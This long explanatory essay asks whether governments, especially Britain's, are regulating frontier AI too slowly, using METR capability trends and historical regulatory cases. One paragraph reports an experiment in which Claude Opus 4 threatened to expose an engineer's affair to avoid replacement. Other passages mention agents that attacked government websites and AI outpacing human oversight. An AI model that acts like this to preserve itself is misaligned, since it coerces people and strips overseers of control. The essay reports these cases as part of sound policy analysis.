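# Are governments moving too slowly on frontier AI safety? The dispute and how ministers defend their pace

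## What is in dispute

Ministers, AI companies and independent researchers have all said that the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems could cause severe harm. They disagree about how quickly states should act on that danger, and by what means. Critics say governments are responding more slowly than the systems improve. Ministers and officials answer that a careful pace is right, and give several reasons, some of which could be wrong even if others are right. The same argument is taking place in Brussels, Washington and the G20 group of large economies. British ministers have defended their pace at the greatest length, and in one week of late 2026 people inside the British state voiced both alarm and the case against a new law.

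On Monday 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before the House of Commons Liaison Committee, the panel of MPs that scrutinises a prime minister's work. Four days earlier, a cyberattack had led the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and most working-age benefits, to take down its online services. Burnham told the MPs that AI tools had enabled the attack. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) notes that he did not explain whether the tools had helped human hackers or had run the attack themselves. He also warned of a "dangerous tipping point" as AI comes closer to improving itself without human direction. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, reports that he promised to seek an international compact on AI during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, and that he set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

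On Friday King Charles III gathered technology executives in London to present ten values for "human-centred" AI. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) gives their formal name as the Dumfries House Principles. Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped draft them. The Ditchley Foundation, which assisted with the discussions, said the principles were not a blueprint for regulation, according to *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

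The next day Blaise Metreweli, chief of the foreign intelligence service MI6, spoke at the Doha Forum, a diplomatic conference in Qatar. Metreweli (2026), in *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, said that with autonomous tools spreading at a time of international tension, "we may face unprecedented danger." Lin (2026), in *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*, reports that she asked developers to let independent evaluators test the most advanced models before release, put defenders first when a model has serious offensive capabilities, and keep a human at the decision point as systems gain autonomy.

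On Sunday a BBC interviewer asked the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, whether the law should force companies to submit their models for such tests. He thought it should not, arguing that a legal duty would be counter-productive if it made Britain lose access to foreign companies' models (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away".

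Metreweli and Reynolds were closer in their views than this sequence suggests. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Reynolds acknowledged the security problems that more capable models bring. Metreweli made her requests to companies and did not ask Parliament for a law. In Associated Press' *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026), she credits the prime minister and the King with recognising that regulation "will lag" the technology, and concludes that people should not "wait to be compelled". Some testing before release already happens in Britain by agreement. The dispute is over whether such testing should become a legal duty, how soon, and whether one country should impose it before others do.

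### The systems and the harms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, and the agents built on them. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights", which the developer adjusts during training. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a contract, write software or answer a question about virology. An agent is a model equipped with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that carries out a task over many steps without waiting for approval at each one. Because the frontier moves as new models are released, a law that sets a fixed technical threshold may cover ordinary systems a few years later.

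In late 2026, American companies, above all Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest publicly available models, and Chinese developers lag behind. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two OpenAI tools took five hours to break the hardest hacking test set by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests models. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, told Burnham in a letter that companies are "now using AI to build their next models" and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. In the first week of December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had brought forward their move to stronger cryptography, after the industry and the US National Security Agency warned that AI could undermine the digital defences that protect online banking and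 government secrets.

Frontier AI safety means preventing severe harm from frontier AI systems, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. In the simplest case, misuse, a person with bad intentions uses a model to help develop a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Malfunction can cause harm without bad intentions, as it did in some of the incidents of 2026, in which companies' own agents acted unpredictably and attacked government websites. The term excludes some issues that people also call AI safety, such as chatbots' effects on mental health and disputes over copyright. Legislators who care most about those issues may want quite different laws.

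Loss of control, which is harder to picture, means that an AI system acts against its instructions in ways that people cannot readily stop or reverse. A 2025 experiment illustrates the worry on a small scale. Researchers at Anthropic let their model Claude Opus 4 read the emails of a fictional company, which showed that an engineer was having an affair and planned to replace the model with another system. In most runs, Lin writes, the model threatened to reveal the affair if he went ahead. The researchers had designed the scenario so that blackmail was a last resort, so the result does not show how often a model would behave this way in ordinary use. It does show that a model can work against the people in charge of it without anyone asking it to.

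The worry grows with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build a more capable successor, which then helps to build the next. If each round takes less time than the last, the people who are supposed to check the systems may fall behind. Metreweli called the process "imminent". De Zoete and Burnikell believed that capabilities could outpace the ability to oversee and control them, but said they "remain highly uncertain".

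An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can correct a fault, block a user or withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, a later fix changes only the copies of people who choose to install it. "It is a one-way door," Metreweli said. A government that wants to examine an open-weight model before it can do damage therefore has to do so before release. Chinese developers are among the leaders in open-weight models. In August 2026 Alibaba said that users had downloaded its Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months.

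### What a state can do

The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for general-purpose models, meaning legal duties whose breach carries a penalty. Britain has no equivalent. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, as saying that beyond sector-specific laws and general emergency powers there is "nothing framed specifically at frontier models". Existing regulators, such as Ofcom for communications and the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data, handle AI within their fields.

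Governments can also legislate in outline, using an enabling power, which is a clause that lets ministers make detailed rules later without a new act. For example, Parliament might require developers to submit to tests and leave ministers to specify which models and which tests. This suits a fast-moving technology because ministers can revise a regulation more quickly than Parliament can pass an act. However, legislators have less chance to amend the detail, and the power gives no protection unless ministers use it.

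A voluntary commitment is a company's promise that no law enforces. The Dumfries House Principles are broad commitments of this kind, but others are more specific. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic can require it to leave out certain categories of information, including customer data and model architecture details. This is real scrutiny, but Anthropic chose to allow it, and nothing obliges its competitors to do the same.

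Government testing can be based on legal powers or on agreement with developers. In pre-release testing, someone other than the developer examines a model before the public can use it. Metreweli compared this to the safety assessment of aircraft and medicines. The comparison is useful up to a point, but an aviation or medicines regulator can keep a product off the market by refusing approval. A body that tests by agreement can report its findings to the developer and its own ministers, but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

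International agreements range from legally binding treaties to political declarations with no legal force. Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would have four "guardrails": human control, transparency, independent checks and the prevention of misuse. Metreweli wants Britain and China to agree on crisis hotlines, incident reporting and testing. An international agreement need not rule out action at home, and Business Quarter notes that Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections before the negotiations end.

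### The institutions

AISI is not a regulator and has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release, so it depends on developers for early access. Metreweli compared its funding of £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion. *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026) gives the share as 0.004 per cent. The comparison is loose, since the larger figure covers all AI spending and one country's testing body need not grow in step with it. The gap is still wide enough to raise the question of whether the testers can keep up.

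Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce, replaced the US AI Safety Institute in 2025. CAISI likewise tests models under agreements with their developers. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger powers. It supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act and can demand documents and evaluate models, and the Commission can fine companies that break the rules.

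Parliamentary committees question ministers, take evidence and publish recommendations, which a government may decline. Besides the Liaison Committee, two committees matter in the British debate. One is the Business and Trade Committee, whose chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, wants a dedicated AI safety law. The other is the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses. It called for a single independent body, set up in law, to oversee AI in a 100-page report published in September 2026.

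### Who is arguing

The dispute does not simply set ministers and companies against legislators, researchers and campaigners. British ministers differ among themselves, at least in tone. Burnham speaks of a tipping point, while the health secretary, Wes Streeting, has described AI risks as largely "traditional challenges with modern technology". The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said he will not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". One of his reasons was that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier model in Britain, and that the country had therefore in effect banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would surpass human abilities. Buyers told Breese that this overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the owners, which does not amount to a ban.

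Officials are divided too. De Zoete, Burnikell and Metreweli have issued some of the starkest warnings to come from any government, but other officials fear that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator is created, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. Legislators who want a law disagree about which one, because some are thinking of a future catastrophe and others of harm that AI is doing now. Campaigners face the same choice, and some press for a halt to superintelligence, which would leave most present uses of AI untouched.

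Researchers often work for the AI companies, and they too draw different conclusions from similar fears. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems act as people intend), said that Coxon was right and personally estimated the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than one in ten. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had a different emphasis, telling Breese that only the companies that develop and deploy agents can bear responsibility for what the agents do.

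Industry is also divided. Anthropic warned prospective investors in October that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and continues to build more capable models. Jaan Tallinn, who has invested in Anthropic, appeared on the same BBC programme as Reynolds and called for a pause in AI training.

### How ministers defend their pace

Ministers and officials who resist an early law rely on four main arguments:

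- The evidence about the most serious risks is still weak, and a government that waits for better evidence will write better rules.
- A state should first build up its own expertise and its defences against attack, so that it can cope with harmful systems and knows what to legislate for.
- A national law could lead foreign developers to withhold their best models, including from the people who need them for defence.
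- No single country can control a technology that companies develop elsewhere, so effective rules have to be international.

Reynolds used the last three in a single interview.

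## Ways to judge whether a government is slow

All four arguments are responses to the charge that governments are slow, but "slow" can refer to speed, timing or adequacy. Speed is how long a measure takes to go from first proposal to the day it applies. Timing is whether it applies before the harm occurs. Adequacy is whether it does enough once it applies.

Two hypothetical countries start work on an AI safety law in January 2027. Country A passes one in three months. It requires developers to publish a safety policy but gives officials no power to check whether they follow it. Country B takes three and a half years to pass a law and train inspectors, who can test a model and block its release. In January 2031 a developer finishes a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Country A acted quickly, years before the danger, but its law cannot stop the release. Country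 B was slow by most legislative standards, but its inspectors were ready six months before the model was finished. If the same model had appeared in January 2029, Country B would have been too late with the same law and timetable.

Whether a measure is timely depends on the technology as much as on the legislature. A measure can also come too early, because legislators who write it before anyone knows which capabilities matter may regulate the wrong ones.

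### What the usual yardsticks can show

The easiest way to judge a government's pace is against its own promises. Burnham has said that he will seek an international compact during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, so anyone can check by the end of that year whether he did. A missed date is good evidence of slippage, because ministers chose it knowing their own timetable, but it is not a reliable measure of danger. The test also gives ministers a reason to promise vaguely, because a government that promises nothing can never be late by this standard.

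Comparing a government with those of other countries shows what is feasible. The EU has passed binding rules for general-purpose models, so legislatures can pass such rules. But being first does not make a law effective, and all countries could be moving too slowly. The comparison also depends on which date is used, since a law can pass in one year, apply in the next and carry penalties only later.

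Harm already done is the most solid evidence that a government is slow, but it arrives later than any other kind. The attack that led the Department for Work and Pensions to take down its online services suggests that some safeguard was missing, though it is harder to say which one. For example, a duty to test new models before release would have made no difference if the attackers used an old open-weight model. A year without incidents does not prove that a government acted in time, since it may have been lucky. Learning from incidents is a reasonable way to make law about harms that people can repair, but a bad way to prepare for a pandemic, where only near misses can give a warning.

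Judging a government's timing before harm occurs requires estimating how AI capability will grow and how long safeguards will take to put in place.

### Response time

Response time is the time from the first signs of a risk to a working safeguard. It has five parts:

response time = recognition + decision + legislation + building an enforcement body + compliance

A government is late when the steps of its response together take longer than the time left before the risk becomes serious. Officials first have to establish that the risk is real. Ministers then decide what to do, and the legislature passes a law. After that, someone has to hire inspectors and write the detailed rules, and companies have to change what they do.

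If the parts take 6, 6, 12, 9 and 6 months, the total is 39 months. If the risk becomes serious in three years, the government is three months late, even though Parliament spent only a year on the bill. Passing the bill in six months would cut the total to 33 months, which is soon enough. Hiring the inspectors while MPs debate the bill would save more time, because the nine months of building would overlap with the twelve months of legislation and cut the total to 30. Adding up the parts therefore overstates the response time of a government that works on several at once. Britain already has a testing body, AISI, which could shorten the building stage.

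Recognition may be taking longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of their November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that those capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". They work at METR, the nonprofit that has had access to Anthropic's systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluating one model typically takes at least one or two weeks, and METR does not cover every release. Companies also hold much of the evidence. METR's study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is heavily redacted, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The writer Ramez Naam complains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence. Officials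 who test models by agreement with companies may see more than the public does, but the legislators who have to vote on a law may not.

### How far AI moves while a law is in progress

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, to complete a set of tasks and records how long they take, though it relies on estimates for some tasks. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. A model with a two-hour horizon would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the model usually finishes much faster.

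If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T/d*) in the *T* months it takes to make a law. The EU's AI Act took roughly 40 months from proposal to entry into force. With *d* = 7, the horizon would double about 5.7 times in 40 months, growing by a factor of about 52.

The result depends heavily on *d*. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, which METR rounds to seven months. The doubling time is 131 days, a little over four months, for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology publication The Information, gives the latest figure as 3.6 months. That figure accompanied METR's November update, in which recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

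| Doubling time | Basis | Growth during a 9-month law | Growth during a 40-month law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Long-run trend, 2019–2025 | 2.4 times | 52 times |
| 4 months | Close to the trend since 2023 | 4.8 times | about 1,000 times |
| 3.6 months | Update of November 2026 | 5.7 times | about 2,200 times |
| 89 days | Trend since 2024, as of January 2026 | 8.4 times | about 13,000 times |

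Long procedures fall much further behind than short ones when progress speeds up. When the doubling time drops from 7 months to 3.6, growth over the faster law's nine months slightly more than doubles, while growth over the slower law's 40 months rises more than fortyfold.

But the figures in the last column are not forecasts. If a horizon of 40 hours grew 2,200-fold, it would reach 88,000 hours, or more than 40 years of one person's work. METR has no tasks that long. In notes that METR (2026) published in January, one of the method's main authors called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". The test tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take months require people to work together.

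Small errors in the doubling time also compound. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But varying a doubling time of 3.6 months by 10 per cent in either direction means the time horizon could grow by anything from 1,100 to 5,200 times over 40 months, compared with 4.8 to 6.9 times over nine. A legislature that needs 40 months to act can be fairly sure that AI systems will have changed greatly by the time it finishes, but it cannot know by how much.

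Scores on fixed sets of problems can move just as quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which a model must work out the rules of small, unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one. That took eight months, less time than the quicker law in the table took. The gap between the two November scores shows why it is risky to write a test result into a rule, since the same model can pass or fail depending on the software around it.

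### Why longer tasks do not mean more danger

The time horizon measures how hard a task is for a person, and hard tasks are often harmless, so a 2,200-fold increase while a legislature deliberates does not mean AI becomes 2,200 times more dangerous. Reorganising a company's accounting software might take an engineer a week, while writing a blackmail threat, as Claude Opus 4 did in Anthropic's experiment, takes minutes. How much harm a model can do depends on what it knows about weapons or computer intrusion, who can use it, how it behaves when nobody is checking, and how well people have protected the likely targets. AISI's hacking tests come closer to measuring danger because they test a harmful skill directly, although they too don't account for how well targets are protected.

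The measure is also based on a narrow range of tasks. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. This weakness matters to a government worried about AI that automates AI research, since choosing what to investigate is a large part of research.

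A 50 per cent success rate is also more useful to some users than to others. METR points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the machine succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. An attacker who can try a thousand targets and needs to breach only one can manage with a far lower rate. AI may therefore become useful for attacks that involve tasks of a given length before it is dependable enough for legitimate work of the same length.

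Task length is an uneven measure even of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR estimates a time horizon of under four minutes for GPT-4 and about an hour for Claude Sonnet 3.7, so much of the growth between those two models came in the range where difficulty hardly rose. Outside that range, Fithian found the relation close to METR's assumption, so the correction weakens the most recent part of the trend less.

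### How much time is left

A government that knows its own response time must still compare it with the time left, and estimates of the time left vary widely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's November estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

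Based on these numbers, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*). This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and dismiss its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Reaching it would not itself be a catastrophe, but human oversight could plausibly start to fall behind then. A government that introduced a bill in early December 2026 and passed it in nine months would have about four months before the end of 2027 to set up a regulator and bring companies into line.

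Naam thinks such forecasts rest on the wrong data. He compared projected time horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research work. For September 2026 he reconstructed a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80 per cent success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He answers three objections: that he projected the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI capability, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Even if these objections explain most of the gap, his comparison is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a description of what AI does in an office.

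Forecasts of this kind are also unstable. In August the member of the AI Futures Project who expected the fastest progress gave a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, the whole group's forecast had moved to 2027. METR notes that changing a single parameter in the group's model can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer to anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

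A government can still reason about lateness without knowing when the risk will become serious. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is equally likely to become serious in any month of the next ten years. A response that takes 40 months then has a one in three chance of being late, and one that takes nine months has about a one in thirteen chance. Each month of delay adds 0.8 percentage points. If the same risk is spread over only three years, the 40-month response is certain to be late, the nine-month one has a one in four chance, and each month of delay adds 2.8 points. People who disagree about how long is left will therefore disagree about how much a year's consultation raises the chance of being late, even if they agree on everything else.

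### The pacing problem

Legal scholars were worrying about this mismatch long before it became a dispute about AI. The tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it is known as the pacing problem, and it is the subject of a 2011 collection by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. In his chapter, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued that technology was accelerating while lawmaking was, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures deadlock, agencies find it increasingly hard to revise their rules, and courts take years to decide. This leaves some technologies under outdated rules and others with none. Marchant saw two basic remedies. One was to slow the technology, as Tallinn's proposed pause in AI training would do. The other was to improve the law's capacity to adapt, which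 is the approach of most proposals for an AI bill.

The encyclopaedia entry *Collingridge dilemma* quotes a blunter version of the idea from the business writer Larry Downes: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". This fits the figures in the table above, but it treats new statutes as the only kind of law.

Much of the law adapts without new statutes. Courts apply old rules on negligence and fraud to new machines, and a regulator such as the Information Commissioner's Office can act against an AI company that mishandles personal data without waiting for an AI act. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses has long distinguished between technologies that need their own rules and those that existing rules cover. Counting the months since a government last passed an AI law can therefore exaggerate how far the law lags behind the technology.

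This objection is convincing for harms like fraud, where a victim can sue or a prosecutor can bring charges. It is weaker for sudden, irreversible harms, because courts mostly act after the event. Marchant gives the half-joking example of opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, who asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop it because they feared it could destroy the Earth. The court refused to halt the start-up while it considered the case, and a spokesperson said a full decision might take several years. The fear was groundless, but if it had been justified, the decision would have come too late to prevent the harm.

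Marchant's own remedy for AI is soft law, meaning codes, standards and principles that carry no legal penalty. Marchant concedes in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* that it "may be the worst form of governance, except for all the others". Soft law shortens response time by removing the legislative stage, but it is less adequate because a company that ignores a code may face nothing worse than criticism.

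### Collingridge's dilemma

Lawmakers cannot solve the pacing problem through efficiency alone, because people seldom know a technology's harmful effects while they can still change the technology. In *The social control of technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge (1980) argued that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early on, and that by the time the effects are plain, the technology is often too embedded in society and the economy for anyone to control it easily. He called this the dilemma of control. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that the knowledge comes late because many effects appear only once people have built products with a technology and used them on a large scale.

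The policy analyst Adam Thierer regards the dilemma as a restatement of the pacing problem with a built-in solution, which is to control the technology while it is young. His reading covers at most half of the dilemma, which gives critics a reason to urge early action but also gives ministers a reason to expect that an early law will be a bad one.

Collingridge doubted that better prediction would solve the problem. He argued instead for keeping decisions correctable, so that a society can discover its mistakes and undo them without unacceptable harm or expense. On this view, a government should consider how hard any measure would be to reverse, including a decision to wait.

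The dilemma also rests on assumptions that may not hold. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three, concerning time, knowledge and power. Roughly, these are that a technology has distinct early and late stages, that knowledge of its effects arrives mainly in the late stage, and that somebody had the power to steer it in the early one. Frontier AI only partly fits these assumptions. Many people already depend on today's models, so the technology is well past its early stage, yet developers replace those models every few months with systems whose effects nobody has seen. Officials who did not test one model before its release may still be able to test the next, but they cannot recall the first if its developer has published the weights.

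## How fast governments acted on earlier technologies

Governments have usually been slow to regulate new technologies, so a slow response to AI would not be unusual. The table covers five well-documented cases. "Warning" means the first time relevant experts raised the danger outside their own circle. An "effective rule" is one that somebody could enforce on most of those causing the harm.

| Technology | First serious warning | Earlier step | First effective rule | Gap |
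|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton mills (Britain) | 1784 | Act of 1802, without inspectors | Act of 1833 | 49 years |
| Recombinant DNA (US) | 1973 | Voluntary moratorium, 1974 | Federal guidelines, 1976 | 3 years |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974 | US ban on most spray-can uses, 1978 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 years |
| Thalidomide (US) | November 1961 | Drug law of 1938, already in force | Drug law of October 1962 | 11 months |
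| Social media (Britain) | 2008 | Voluntary European principles, 2009 | Child-safety duties, 2025 | 17 years |

AI's place in this table depends on the starting date. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Britain has since gone three and a half years without a binding rule for frontier models, which is already longer than the American gaps for thalidomide and recombinant DNA but far shorter than the other three. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply a little over two years after the statement, largely because the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021. If the count starts in 1951, when the mathematician Alan Turing said in a lecture that machines might eventually take control, AI is the slowest case in the table, though no legislature could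 have done much in response to that warning.

The usual pace is a poor standard, however. Only with recombinant DNA did the effective rule clearly come before anyone was hurt.

### Laws without inspectors

In 1784 Manchester doctors raised concerns about children's health after an outbreak of "putrid fever" at a cotton mill owned by Robert Peel, father of the later prime minister. Eighteen years later Peel took the first factory law, the Health and Morals of Apprentices Act 1802, through Parliament. It limited apprentices, mostly orphans and pauper children, to 12 hours' work a day and banned them from working at night. Magistrates appointed local "visitors" to enforce it. Eves explains in *Two steps forward, one step back* that this failed because many of the magistrates owned mills and some of the visitors were clergymen with mill owners among their parishioners.

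A second act, in 1819, barred children under nine from cotton mills and limited those under 16 to 12 hours a day. According to UK Parliament's *Early factory legislation*, enforcement "remained a serious problem". Magistrates could inspect a mill only after two witnesses had sworn that it was breaking the law, and by 1825 there had been just two prosecutions.

The 1833 Act created four salaried inspectors, who could enter mills, question workers and make regulations, the last an early example of an enabling power. They had over 3,000 mills to cover, mostly on horseback or by carriage, and one died of overwork within three years. Their assistants had no right to enter mills until 1844 because of a drafting oversight. UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act* calls the inspectorate "far too small" and says that owners widely evaded the law. Even so, Eves records that the inspectors brought 868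 cases against 397 employers in 1838. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, uses this history in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) to argue for building expert institutions as well as passing laws.

The 1802 Act gave later reformers some help. Innes points out in *Origins of the Factory Acts* that they could argue Parliament had already accepted responsibility for factory conditions, leaving only the questions of how far to regulate and how. But it still took 31 years to get inspectors. The anti-slavery campaign and the reform of Parliament in 1832 were among the things that helped, as was support from some employers. In 1831 the MP John Cam Hobhouse told the Commons that leading manufacturers wanted a ban on night work, because mills that kept to the existing law could not compete with small ones that ran all night.

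Gathering evidence also helped factory reform. In 1832 Michael Sadler, the MP behind a bill for a ten-hour day, objected to sending it to a committee because he thought this would cause delay and find nothing new. He lost the argument, and the testimony the committee heard shocked the public. Parliament passed the Factory Act the following year.

### Two quick responses

Thalidomide was a sedative, first sold in West Germany in 1957, that many women took for morning sickness. In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked it to missing or shortened limbs in newborns, and the manufacturer withdrew it within two weeks. By then it had harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. In October 1962 the US Congress passed a law requiring companies to prove that a new drug worked and to wait for explicit approval before selling it.

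Congress could move in 11 months because the drafting and most of the institution-building had already happened. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959 and had a bill before Congress, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already existed to enforce it. In the response-time formula, the disaster shortened the time taken to decide.

An older law spared most American families from thalidomide. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the following year Congress gave the FDA power to hold back drugs whose makers had not shown them to be safe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, used that power to keep the drug thalidomide off the American market while she asked for more data.

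Britain had no such law, and many British mothers took the drug. In 1963 ministers set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs. It had no legal powers, but drug companies promised not to market a product against its advice. Parliament followed this voluntary arrangement with a licensing law in 1968. The committee had a stronger position than AISI, whose findings do not bind developers.

Scientists working on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, raised the alarm about their own work. At a summer school in Sicily in 1971, the biochemist Paul Berg described joining DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. About eighty people stayed up until around midnight discussing the hazards, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. Concern spread more widely after a conference in June 1973. In a letter of 26 July 1974, described in *Trust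 in Science*, Berg and other scientists asked colleagues to stop experiments that gave bacteria resistance to antibiotics or genes for toxins, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself.

*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how three working groups of scientists assessed the hazards before a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The conference replaced most of the moratorium with graded precautions, so that riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories. In July 1976 the US government issued guidelines based on this scheme. The guidelines bound only federally funded researchers, but most of the field depended on that money.

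*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that controls need not hold back science, citing Berg's recollection that 33 years of experiments after Asilomar had produced no reported incident. The record supports that point, but it does not show that the controls prevented any harm, because the experiments may never have been very dangerous. Officials began relaxing the controls within three years, which was easy because they were guidelines and not a statute.

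### Acting before proof

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone shields people from ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet observed the damage to ozone. The United States banned most spray-can uses in 1978, but other countries did less, and other uses of CFCs grew.

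In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen steeply each spring. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving CFC consumption by the end of the century. Negotiators finished it before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic losses. Signatories could accept a modest first target because the protocol provided for regular scientific reviews, and in 1990 they replaced that target with a full phase-out. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, which reduced the advantage of staying out.

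Britain was slower to regulate social media. In 2008 the psychologist Tanya Byron reviewed children's online safety for the British government and recommended industry codes more than legislation. The following year companies including Facebook signed voluntary European principles. Ministers published plans for a law in 2019, Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, and its main child-safety duties took effect in July 2025. In October 2026, 18 years after the Byron review, Narayan mentioned having announced a social media ban for under-16s.

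The delay had several causes. Some harms, such as the effect on teenagers' mental health, are still hard to measure, and researchers disagree about their size. Meanwhile the companies gained billions of users, which made any restriction more disruptive. But six of the 17 years came after ministers had decided what kind of law they wanted, so uncertainty about the harm explains only part of the delay.

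### False alarms

People now remember the warnings in all five cases because governments eventually acted. A fair test of early regulation should also count warnings that led to unnecessary rules. Hansen and Tickner tried to count such warnings in health and environmental regulation in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* series. The chapter built on a 2007 article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

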